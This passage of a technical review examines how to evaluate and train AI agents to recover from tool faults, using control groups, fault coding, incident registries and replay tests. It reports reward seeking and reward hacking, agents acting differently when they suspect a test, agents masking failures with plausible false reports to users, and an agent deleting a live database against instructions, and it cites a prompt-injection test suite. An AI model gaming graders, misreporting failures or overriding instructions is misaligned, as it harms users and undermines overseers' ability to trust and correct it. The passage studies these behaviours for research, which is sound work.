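| The fault-trained agent without retrieval or hints | The gain came entirely from advice supplied during the test |

The choice of control can greatly change the apparent benefit. Kraishan cites a recovery rate of 89.86% for *PALADIN*, compared with 23.75% for untrained agents, but agents trained only on successful traces already recovered from between 33% and 51% of failures.

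"Equal training" can mean equal numbers of tasks, attempts or successful runs. Suppose a control agent and a fault-trained agent each make eight attempts at 1,000 tasks, and the control succeeds in 80% of its clean attempts while the fault-trained agent succeeds in 50% of its faulted ones. The control then has 6,400 successful runs to learn from, and the fault-trained agent has 4,000. Matching the successes instead would give the fault-trained agent more attempts. Hou and colleagues reached different conclusions about fine-tuning depending on whether they matched problems, correct solutions or total attempts, so a fault-training study should state what it matched and, if the budget allows, report more than one version.

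Shuffling keeps the same faults and written recoveries but pairs each fault with a recovery written for a different one. A timeout might be followed by the response to a permission error, for example. The developer should swap responses only between examples that use the same tools, or the agent will also learn to make impossible calls. If an agent trained on the shuffled examples recovers as well as one trained on the correct pairs, it did not need to learn which response suits which fault.

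Research on reasoning suggests that the shuffled group may do surprisingly well. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training on only ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, perhaps because the model mainly learned a format. Hou and colleagues' models also benefited from fine-tuning on attempts with wrong final answers, possibly because many of the intermediate steps were right. In fault training, even an unsuitable recovery teaches the agent to try something after an error instead of giving up. That could account for much of the gain in an agent whose main problem is giving up.

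Reinforcement learning has no written responses to shuffle, so the closest equivalent is to shuffle the rewards among the faulted runs in each group. The agent then gets the same exposure to faults without learning which actions worked.

*PALADIN*'s Llama agent lost its advantage when stored advice was removed, but an agent that always had such advice in training may also fail because it is not used to working without it. A fuller comparison would therefore include an agent trained without the advice.

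The reverse comparison, in which the control agent gets a short warning, takes little effort and is worth adding. Kraishan describes earlier work in which models often accepted wrong answers from a deliberately faulty calculator but caught more of them after a brief disclaimer in the prompt. If a sentence such as "tools may return outdated records" helps the control as much as fault training helps the other agent, the trained agent may have learned little more than to be suspicious of its tools.

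A fault-trained agent could beat all these control groups on the practised faults by memorizing the injector's message and the response that always worked. So the control groups also need to take the swap test and the other probes.

### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may also recover well because it recognizes a test and works out what the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on it, from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. A reward seeker may behave exactly as intended, for example by refusing to cheat on a programming task because a grader would probably notice. In the shop, it might look up an order before resending because it expects the grader to count refunds. It would then pass the swap test,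 but it might skip the lookup in production if it thought nobody was counting refunds there.

Varied training helps against the other shortcuts but may make this one more likely. A fixed message or position stops being useful when the environments differ, but working out how the grader awards points can help in all of them. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training makes reward seeking dominant even if it is initially rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking.

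The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither experiment tested recovery from faults, but the same method would apply. A developer could teach several checkpoints of the shop's agent that the grader rewards short runs while the shop wants every uncertain cancellation checked. If later checkpoints increasingly skipped the check, the agent's checking would seem to depend on the reward.

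Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such suspicions can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that after reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model's reasoning about tests and rewards could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was being evaluated. A model can also correctly recognize a test but be wrong about what the test rewards.

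An agent can recognize a simulated shop from order numbers like 0001, customers who all write in the same style, or three tool failures in a row. An evaluator can replace these with realistic records and a low fault rate, then run the same faults with and without a line in the prompt that describes the session as a test. If the fault-trained agent checks the order much more often with the line, and the control does not, its test score overstates how careful it will be with real customers. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the agent may have recognized the test in both runs from a clue the evaluator failed to remove.

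## How closely do injected faults resemble production failures?

Realistic order numbers and customers make a simulated shop harder to recognize as a test, but its faults may still differ from those of a real shop. Training transfers if it improves the agent's performance under P, the mix of faults in production. Most developers choose their training mix, Q, without having measured P. To compare Q with P, they need records of real failures, a common way of describing injected and real faults, and some idea of how the records were produced.

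### Describing both on the same fields

Fault names are too coarse for this comparison. "Timeout", for example, can mean a lost reply or a request that never ran. A better method is to code every injected fault and production incident on the same five fields, as the table does for a training timeout and an invented incident at the shop.

| Field | Timeout in training | Incident in production |
|---|---|---|
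| Cause | The injector blocks the call | A database move leaves `get_order` reading an old copy |
| Visible signal | An error message | None, because the record looks normal |
| Persistence | Gone at the second attempt | Lasts three days, until an engineer repairs it |
| Delay before the problem shows | None | Two days, until the warehouse notices refunds for shipped goods |
| Other faults at the same time | None | `cancel_order` times out more often during the move |

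Each field can change what the agent ought to do. Retrying makes sense only if the fault will clear soon, and with a long delay the agent may have finished the task before anyone can see a problem. The last field, which is easy to overlook, matters during the database move, when the checking agent's lookup after a timeout returns an old status. The injector in *Bench2Robust* draws its random faults separately for each call, so two tools fail together only by coincidence.

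The people coding the descriptions should not know which ones came from the injector, and at least two of them should code the same sample independently. They also need an "unknown" value, because production records often omit how long a fault lasted or what else was wrong. Coding a missing entry as "none" would make production failures look simpler than they are.

Coverage then has two directions. Let P_k and Q_k be the shares of type k in production and in training.

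- The share of production incidents that training covers is the sum of P_k over all types with Q_k > 0.
- The share of training faults with a real counterpart is the sum of Q_k over all types with P_k > 0.

The shares below are invented.

| Fault type | Production | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% | 40% |
| Rate limit | 10% | 30% |
| Old status | 35% | 0% |
| Refund rule changed without notice | 25% | 0% |
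| Garbled reply | 0% | 30% |

Training covers 40% of the production incidents, and 70% of the training faults have a counterpart in production. The first number shows how often the agent will meet something it never practised, and the second shows how much of its practice was relevant. Neither takes account of proportions, since a type counts as covered even if it made up one practice run in a thousand. The total variation distance does:

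D = ½ Σ |P_k − Q_k|

D is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no type in common. Here it is 0.6, so 60% of the training faults would have to change type for the mixes to match.

All three numbers depend on how finely the coders divide the faults. With a single category called "tool problem", coverage is always 100%. Five fields with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so a few hundred incidents would leave most of them empty. Coverage is more informative when reported for each field separately, and then for the few combinations that determine the right response, such as signal with persistence.

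### Training a classifier to tell them apart

Coding can reveal only the differences that the coding scheme covers. To look for others, an evaluator can collect equal numbers of injected and real traces, train a classifier to tell them apart, and measure its accuracy on traces it was not trained on. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. A classifier given only the fault type could reach an accuracy of at most (1 + D)/2, which is 80% in the invented example.

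A classifier can reach high accuracy by recognizing the simulated shop rather than the faults, because the shop probably has its own patterns, like the prompt collections in Fomin's study. The evaluator should therefore train a second classifier on clean runs from the same two sources. If it separates clean runs with 95% accuracy and the first one separates faulted runs with 96%, nearly all of the difference comes from the shop. Comparing real faults from two different months or companies gives another baseline, because real records also differ from one another. All traces of one incident have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier can succeed by recognizing the incident.

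Low accuracy means little when there are few incidents. For a classifier that is guessing, the standard error of the AUC on m injected and n real traces is

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

With 22 injected faults and 22 production failures, the standard error of a guessing classifier's AUC is about 0.09, so an AUC of 0.65 would still be compatible with guessing. Even a reliable difference between the two groups may not matter to the agent. If the classifier relies on punctuation in the error messages, the developer can fix that in an afternoon. A difference in how long faults last matters more because it changes when the agent should stop retrying.

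### What public records can establish

These comparisons need a sample of production incidents, which public records do not provide. A GitHub issue shows only that a fault occurred at least once, so the links from fault types to GitHub issues in *AgentRobustBench* are evidence that the faults are real, but not that they are common.

Shah and colleagues drew their 385 defects from 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes. They chose the sample size to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but that margin applies only to that collection, not to agents in use. Each defect counts once, no matter how much disruption it caused. Of the 385 defects, 234 came from frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, and only 37 came from finished applications.

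The collection also favours faults that somebody noticed, diagnosed and repaired by changing the project's code. If a payment company's server times out, the project may have nothing to repair, so the timeout leaves no issue behind. Network problems, including timeouts, were the symptom in 17 of the 352 defects (4.8%) in the published table of symptoms. Silent faults may also be missing, because nobody noticed them. One developer in the accompanying survey wrote that many failures involve output that "looks correct but is logically wrong".

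The records still show which causes tend to produce which signals. Of 28 defects that appeared as installation failures, 26 came from outdated dependencies, so an installation failure nearly identifies its cause. Of 45 that appeared as unhandled exceptions, only 19 came from the most common cause, which was one component failing to pass errors on properly to the next. An injector can therefore reproduce the right signals with the wrong mix of causes.

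Registries of public incidents are closer to real use. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merged reports of the same event. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation. One record describes a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

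| Kind of record | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the totals as a 38% chance that an incident causes harm, because the share depends on what people published and what the registry collected. If the registry had contained twice as many vulnerability reports and demonstrations, with the same rate of harm among them, the share would have been 24%. Individual publishers also affect the results. Of the 336 records where a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but this rises to 40% if the ten websites that supplied the most records are left out.

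The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Among those 336 records, the share with real harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. The rise disappears among failures without an attacker, where all four assistant records and 13 of the 16 fully autonomous agent records involved harm, although these numbers are very small.

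The registry is better suited to finding gaps in a test. Kumar and colleagues checked it against InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the result of a tool call. They mapped the cases to three of the registry's twelve kinds of system. Because the twelve kinds are not equally common, this doesn't show what share of incidents InjecAgent covers. The more important gap is that every InjecAgent case has an attacker, so the suite contains nothing like the 92 failures without one. A single well-documented record is enough to establish that kind of gap, because doing so doesn't require estimating how often such failures happen.

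### One system's own incidents

An operator who logs every incident in one system avoids some of these selection effects. One small record of this kind comes from a personal-assistant system that has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. Over eight weeks, its operator documented 22 incidents and traced the root cause of each in a postmortem.

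At least 28 times across these incidents, the error signal never reached a person in a form that anyone could act on. The causes included platform quirks, wrong design assumptions, code that discarded errors, and gaps in operation and record-keeping. In the most dangerous group, a language model turned the failure into a fluent, plausible story for the user. In the shop, for example, `get_order` might return nothing and the agent might tell the customer that the parcel is on its way.

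The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, but people looking at what the user saw caught about 70% of the silent failures. The incidents stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. The operator later audited 15 incidents and found that the checks had prevented none of them, although they would now block 87% from recurring.

This record covers silent failures by design, so it can't show what share of all failures is silent. It also omits the number of tasks the system completed, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. It does show that delays of weeks occur in real use, whereas most injected faults appear and end within one episode.

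### A fault mix without measurements

An injector needs a proportion for every fault, even if no one has measured it. One injector used in a reliability comparison of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has the following mix.

| Fault | Share of injected faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Rate limit | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
| Incomplete data | 5% |
| Unreadable response | 3% |
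| Empty response | 2% |

The documentation describes these as common production failures but cites no log or survey for their shares, so the shares are best treated as assumptions. The first four faults are explicit and make up 90% of the mix. The mix includes no fault like an outdated order status or a plausible wrong value, so an agent could score perfectly without having to doubt a normal-looking result.

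The mix looks very different from both the GitHub defects, where network problems are rare, and the assistant's incidents, where the signal went missing. It could still be accurate, because timeouts may well be the most common fault that agents meet, and neither of the other collections would show it. Dong and colleagues came closer to measuring this by counting the errors in their tool logs, but those logs came from public benchmarks rather than production.

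The rate at which faults reach the agent is also uncertain. The injector selects 20% of calls for a fault. According to its published code, it then makes up to three attempts to complete the call itself, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see a fault in only

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 2.1%

of calls, and about four in five tasks with ten calls would contain no fault at all. The accompanying text describes the retries as the agent's own, so the code may not match what happened in the experiment. If it does, the scarcity of faults could help explain why most of the 15 models scored close to the maximum on this part of the comparison.

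### Errors that need no injector

An agent can also fail while every tool works, for example by cancelling order 4471 instead of 4417. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and in some cases a command line. They linked tasks from *MyPCBench*, a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, into 477 longer workflows. The result of one task became an input to the next, and the correct value was known at every step.

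Six agents attempted the workflows, and the researchers annotated 619 failed runs. They defined the root cause of a failure as the earliest action, not later undone by the agent, without which it could still have completed the task. Planning errors accounted for 21.2% of root causes and perception errors for 36.1%, or 57.3% together. In one planning error, GPT 5.5 had to summarize a document and email the summary, but it invented a work plan and a deadline without opening the document. In one perception error, another agent counted nine award categories in a list of ten and ordered nine trophies. Another 23.5% of failures came from stopping too early or running out of steps.

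The remaining 19.1% were execution errors, in which the agent chose a sensible action but carried it out incorrectly, for example by clicking in the wrong place or typing the wrong text. Hu and colleagues compared this share with estimates for two training datasets. GUI-Reflection contains errors that its designers injected into successful runs on a phone. AgentNet contains mistakes that people made while demonstrating tasks on a computer.

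| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Execution errors | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CUA-Recovery* test set | Agents' own failures | 19.1% | 59.7 |
| GUI-Reflection | Injected | 71.2% | 3.8 |
| AgentNet | Human demonstrations | 84.3% | 18.8 |

The difference in execution errors alone makes D between the injected errors and the agents' own errors at least 0.52. A classifier given only whether an error was an execution error could correctly identify its source 76% of the time.

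The classification could explain part of the gap. "Ineffective action", at 12.6% of root causes, counts as a perception error, but one example is an agent that clicked the same spot more than sixty times. Moving the whole group to execution would raise execution's share to 31.7%, still less than half its share in GUI-Reflection. The figures for the other two datasets come from samples of 100 runs each, so the GUI-Reflection figure has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. Run length probably matters more than the classification, because a four-step task offers few chances to plan badly. Longer injected runs might have a more similar mix of errors.

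The agents' own errors also took much longer to show than those in GUI-Reflection, where every error is designed to show at the step where it occurs. In 78.1% of cases, the error became apparent three or more steps after the root cause, with a median delay of 17 steps. For example, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, but the error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished. The median delay partly reflects run length, since in 60% of the cases where evidence appeared, it appeared only at the final step.

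All of these failures occurred on benchmarks without anyone injecting an error, but the tasks, applications and user were still artificial. Three weaker open models supplied 1,867 of the 2,250 situations in the final test, so the root causes may describe their failures better than those of stronger agents. Experts preparing the test also repaired unrelated earlier mistakes so that each situation had exactly one root cause. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes the combinations of errors that the fifth field is meant to record.

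### Training on the agents' own errors

In the test, an agent takes over a failed run between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause, without warning that something is wrong. The six agents first took over their own failures and noticed the error at most 44.0% of the time. GPT 5.5 had the highest rate of completing a task at least once in three attempts, 25.5%, but its results at all six takeover points rest on only 69 situations. Averaged across agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent had noticed the error and 12.2% when it had not, so noticing helped only a little, as in Kraishan's experiments.

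Agents that performed well from a fresh start did not always catch their own errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the original *MyPCBench* tasks but noticed no more than 18.5% of the errors it had inherited from its own earlier work.

To build training examples, Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the weaker models, a failed run and a hint about which step was wrong. If it could not finish the task in eight attempts, they added the evidence that contradicted the error, and after eight more failed attempts they also identified the affected data. If those attempts also failed, a teacher model got one try. The researchers kept only continuations that completed the task, then removed the hints so the model would learn to find the error unaided. This gave 8,577 examples from 377 workflows, none of which appeared in the test.

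The recognition rates in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* come from this experiment. The table adds the experiment's other results. The control is the model trained on successful runs of the same workflows. The first two columns are averages over the takeover points.

| Training | Inherited errors: requirements met | Inherited errors: tasks completed | Fresh start: *MyPCBench* | Fresh start: *Odysseys* |
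|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Compared with the control, recovery training raised the completion rate by only 1.6 points on tasks with an inherited error, but by 10.7 points on ordinary *MyPCBench* tasks and 6.5 points on *Odysseys*, a set of tasks on live websites outside the training environment. Agents make their own errors in ordinary tasks, and an agent that corrects them early will finish more often. That would explain why the gains were larger on tasks where nobody had placed an error in advance.

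The control shows that extra practice with the same workflows can't explain the whole difference, but other explanations remain possible. The teacher model made about 3,350 attempts at situations that the smaller model could not solve even with hints. If the successful runs included fewer of these teacher attempts, imitating the teacher could explain some of the difference. The paper also reports only one training run for each version.

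Hu and colleagues then tested the trained model on other agents' failures. When it took over immediately after the root cause, it completed 16.6% of Kimi-K3's failed tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. For EvoCUA-32B's failures, the rates were 12.7% for the trained model and 6.4% for EvoCUA-32B. When the trained model took over 20 steps later, it did worse than either original agent. The recovery skill therefore works on other agents' errors, at least when the error is recent. It is less clear how much of that skill came from the training, because the untrained Qwen model did not attempt these situations.

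### More variety without more realism

A developer who finds gaps in an injector could ask a language model to write more varied faults. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) tested this idea on OpenStack, conventional software for running cloud services. They compared ProFIPy, which makes small edits according to fixed rules, with two language models for code, versions of Qwen and DeepSeek that they had fine-tuned on 5,007 real bugs that escaped testing in other projects.

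In each of the 122 trials, the researchers put one faulty function into either the service that runs virtual machines or the one that manages storage. They then ran the same sequence of operations, which included starting a machine, attaching storage, and writing and reading data. They checked the system's state as well as its error messages, because a request can return "success" and still leave the storage unusable.

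All three methods changed the same 37 functions. The rule-based faults caused a visible or hidden failure in 19 of them, the DeepSeek faults in 18 and the Qwen faults in 22. The kinds of failure differed more than the totals, as the results for the 20 shared functions in the virtual-machine service show.

| Outcome | Fixed rules | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service crashes at start-up | 1 | 6 | 5 |
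| Operation reports success but leaves a bad state | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The language models did add variety. They produced changes that no rule in the catalogue described, and even when they altered the same function in this service, their faults led to the same kind of failure only 55% of the time. But they often rewrote larger parts of a function, which made it more likely to crash immediately. The fixed rules made small edits that usually let the program continue, so a wrong value had time to reach other components. The rules would therefore have produced more failures like those in the personal assistant.

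De Rosa and colleagues caution that a plausible code change is not necessarily a realistic fault, even when the model that wrote it learned from real bugs. They did not compare either set with failures recorded in production OpenStack installations, so their experiment can't show which set more closely resembles production failures. The samples are also small. DeepSeek's crash rate across all trials in the virtual-machine service was 6 out of 21 (95% interval 14% to 50%).

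They suggest using language models to generate possible faults, checking these against real defects, and turning the useful ones into fixed rules that others can reproduce. The shop's developer could do the same with the database move. A model might generate twenty variations on it, but the developer would have to check the incident log to learn whether old order statuses usually last for seconds or for days.

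## Can recorded incidents be replayed as tests?

A replay rebuilds a recorded situation so that another agent can act in it. The shop's developer could use one to test a new agent with the same customers during the same database move. The fault's cause, wording and timing would then come from a real incident instead of a guess. But a log records only what one agent did and saw, and a new agent will often do something else.

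### From log entry to test

A replay test has seven steps:

1. Select incidents by a rule chosen in advance.
2. Remove private data.
3. Restore the environment to its state before the fault.
4. Reproduce the fault.
5. Let the new agent act, several times.
6. Score the final state and what the agent told the customer.
7. Repeat the test without the fault, as a control.

Removing private data can also remove the cause of the incident. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that turns recorded runs into regression tests, which check that an old failure has not come back. The tool redacts secrets before it stores anything, but keeps the structure that the tests depend on. One of the paper's six simulated incidents is a refund whose amount came from the order number. In the shop, that would be a refund of €4,417 for order 4417. If the developer replaced order numbers with random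 letters, the agent could no longer make this error. Using a different four-digit number consistently in the messages and the database would keep the error possible.

Restoring the environment is harder, because logs rarely contain a full copy of it. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the files and software behind real coding sessions from the recorded tool outputs. It then reruns the original tool calls, and a language model scores how closely each result matches the record, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.9175, and 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces were accepted. The rejected ones may not be typical, because sessions that depended on a lot of unrecorded data are harder to rebuild.

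Even when a replay produces the same results as the original run, it may not reproduce the same state. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test verdict. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the difference was harmless text about when a login expires. If printed text is ignored, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets.

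One run passed every check under both settings, yet the two rebuilt states behaved differently afterwards. In one state, each of 20 logins had produced a different access token. In the other, all 20 had produced the same token, so logging out once made it invalid everywhere. A program that logged out and then tried to add a playlist succeeded in the first state and failed in the second. The recorded agent never tried this, so the difference could not show up in its log. Developers should therefore also test a rebuilt environment with actions that are not in the log.

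### When the new agent leaves the recorded path

Suppose a customer asks the shop to cancel every order that has not shipped. The recorded agent looked up all the orders before cancelling any, and hit a rate limit at step 12. The new agent makes the same first eight calls, but starts cancelling at step 9.

| Step | Recorded agent | Recorded reply | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Verifies the customer, looks up seven orders | Normal results | The same calls |
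| 9 | Looks up order 4417 | "Processing" | Cancels order 4410 |
| 10 | Looks up order 4418 | "Shipped" | – |
| 11 | Looks up order 4419 | "Processing" | – |
| 12 | Cancels order 4410 | Rate-limit error | – |

The recorded reply at step 9 describes order 4417, so it doesn't answer a cancellation. The only recorded reply to a cancellation is the rate-limit error, which would now come three steps early. The error might not have occurred at all, because rate limits depend on the number of calls made, and the new agent has made three fewer. The replay therefore needs a reply that nobody recorded, and somebody has to decide whether the fault would still have happened. That decision is easier for an outage at the payment company, because the agent's actions don't affect it.

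There are four main remedies.

| Remedy | What happens at step 9 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the departure | The run ends | The agent never meets the fault |
| Simulate the later replies | A language model writes a reply | The replies may contradict one another |
| Restore a working environment | The cancellation runs in a copy of the shop | The copy may lack hidden state |
| Move only the fault into a new task | There is no recorded path to leave | The circumstances of the incident are lost |

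The replay program can stop only if it detects the departure. *Chronicle* stops when the number of calls to a tool no longer matches the record, but it doesn't detect a change in order if the counts stay the same. It would answer the new agent's first cancellation with the rate-limit error recorded for the first cancellation.

A developer can also keep the recorded agent's steps up to the error and let the new agent write only what comes next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) does this with recorded chats. For the shop, this would show whether the new agent first reacts sensibly to the rate limit, but not whether it then cancels the right orders. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay that gives a new model the old tool results at every step. This works reasonably well when the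 agent only reads data, but once it changes an order, the recorded results may no longer be true.

Simulated tool replies can look realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test based on 120,000 recorded runs of agents used by its own staff. A language model simulated the tools' replies, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only connections to other sources. Another model tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. Access to this material raised the simulation's win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% means the second model did no better than chance. But a realistic reply can still be wrong. If the simulator confirms a cancellation and later shows the order as open, it has added a silent fault that wasn't in the incident.

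A working copy of the shop avoids such contradictions because every reply comes from the same database. The developer should reproduce the rule behind the fault instead of its position in the log, for example by refusing any call after the eleventh within a minute. An agent that needs fewer calls will never hit the limit. Its run counts as a success for the shop but doesn't test recovery, so a study should report results for all runs and, separately, for those in which the fault occurred.

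Moving only the fault into a new task is the easiest remedy, and the test needs no customer data. It is ordinary fault injection, with the signal, persistence and delay copied from an incident. It also allows more variation than a single recording. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the safety checks in their six incidents, and 110 of them made no difference on the recorded inputs, so no test built from those recordings could have caught them. But handling the same rate limit in ten new tasks doesn't show that an agent would have avoided the original incident.

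### Changing one reply in a recorded run

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) combines recorded replies with live tools. It first runs an agent without a fault and stores every tool reply, then runs it again with one reply changed. Calls that match the record get the stored reply, while calls made after the agent departs from the record go to the real tools. A third run repeats the same fault with a possible remedy, such as an automatic retry. Switching to live tools can give the agent conflicting information, since a stored reply may show an order as open when the live database already lists it as shipped.

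Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios covering 12 fault types. An agent could pass without completing the task, for example by reporting a timeout instead of inventing a result. The best agent, based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 scenarios, and the weakest, based on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. Both did worst on silent data faults, where the best agent passed 29 of 40 scenarios and the weakest passed 13.

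Automatic retries raised the Llama agent's passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. This was almost guaranteed, because the test changes only one reply, so the second call succeeds. On stale data, the agent passed only 3 or 4 out of 10 with any remedy. The scenarios come from two existing benchmarks and from Mazumder and Lia, so the results do not show how agents handle recorded production incidents. However, the method could test this if the changed reply were copied from an incident log.

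### Rebuilding the cause of an incident

A replay can start before the fault or after the damage. Starting before the fault tests whether the new agent would cause the same failure. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) do this for public incidents with a system called ROGUE-AI.

They treat each report as a claim that a particular hazard in the environment led an agent to do harm. In the Replit incident, the reported hazard was a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. The rebuilt version asks an agent to fix a bug during a ban on changes, and running the project's tests wipes live records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same. For a model M, the effect of the hazard is

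τ_M = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without it).

The experimenters set the hazard themselves, so if the incident and control versions differ in nothing else, the difference between their harm rates estimates the hazard's effect. Before the real test, a deliberately reckless script must cause harm in the incident version and none in the control. A model from another company also checks that ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard. After each run, a program uses the files and records to determine whether harm occurred.

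Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports and built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five current models each attempted every version three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. ROGUE-AI's overall reproduction rate is 89%, but that figure combines several kinds of success.

| How the harm was reproduced | Replications |
|---|---|
| By at least one of the five current models | 57 |
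| Only by older or weaker models | 23 |
| Only after changes to the replication | 16 |
| Not at all | 12 |

The five current models alone reproduced 53% of the cases. The 16 changed replications are weaker evidence because the researchers kept adjusting them after seeing them fail. The researchers allowed only limited changes, such as adding more turns or restoring a detail of the product, and applied them to the controls too. The changes alone are therefore unlikely to have caused the harm, but several versions may have been plausible, and the researchers stopped when they found one that worked.

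The average harm rate seems more reliable than the verdict on whether any single incident would repeat. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the test agent caused harm in 11 of 30 runs, close to the original 11 of 33. But the two versions gave the same verdict for only 6 of the 11 incidents.

A successful replication shows that the hazard can cause this harm today, but it cannot prove that the hazard caused the original incident, because the company's logs are private. Seven of the 12 cases that never reproduced involved destructive actions or cloud operations, and their reports described the harmful command but little of what came before it. The company that ran the agent could probably reconstruct these cases better.

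ROGUE-AI provides good evidence that matched replays can test causes, but little evidence about training on injected faults. Of the 108 replications, 60 involve an attacker, and the hazards in the other 48 include ordinary features of the environment, such as a shared database. An agent's attempt to recover from an error was the root cause in only 2 of the 199 eligible incidents.

### Taking over after the damage

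Starting a replay after the damage has occurred tests whether an agent can repair it. For example, the new agent could take over the shop when order 4417 already has two refunds. An agent that always checks before retrying would never send the second refund but might not know how to reverse it, while another might be good at reversing refunds and still send too many. Replaying the cause is usually a better guide to a new agent's own failures, because a careful agent will rarely end up in the situation its predecessor created. Damaged situations are more useful when agents take over from one another, and they can also serve as training material. *CUA-Recovery* used them for both testing and training.

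*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can undo mistakes made on a desktop computer. The researchers repeat the clicks and keystrokes of a successful run several times, and keep the run only if every repetition succeeds. They then replay it up to a chosen step and have a model take wrong actions from there. The agent under test has to return the computer to its state before those actions. To check this, the researchers compare the screens and replay the rest of the original run. If the task still completes, the agent has probably also restored settings that the screen doesn't show.

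Agents rarely returned to an earlier state when left to continue the task. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, restored the earlier state in less than 1% of cases on average. Explicitly telling agents to return to a given state raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. Many tasks can be finished without going back, so the low rates do not mean that agents cannot recover. In full tasks, adding explicit recovery raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8% to 41.6% and lowered that of EvoCUA-32B from 54.9% to 51.6%. Neither change is clear, because each setting was run only twice and some settings had a spread of about four points.

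Requiring every repetition to succeed also excludes tasks that depend on timing or changing websites, which may be common in production incidents.

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole machine instead of replaying actions. Its agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, works through a command line. At the end of each attempt, the researchers save a snapshot before the grading program runs, so that it doesn't include the grader's changes. If the attempt fails, they can restore the snapshot and let an agent continue from there. The agent gets a real reply to any command it tries, including commands that weren't in the recorded attempt.

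A stronger model continued from the failed attempts and produced about 10,000 successful recoveries. Xie and colleagues used 6,000 of them for fine-tuning. In the reinforcement learning that followed, two of every ten groups of runs started from one of the agent's own failures, and each of these groups made 16 attempts from the same snapshot. The table shows success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that start from a clean environment.

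| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 25.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.0% |
| GRPO with restored failures | 34.8% |

Adding restored failures to ordinary GRPO raised the score by 6.8 points, or six tasks. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of about 7 points, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain. Encouragingly, the trained agent also beat the untrained one by 6.7 to 12.4 points when other programs connected it to the command line.

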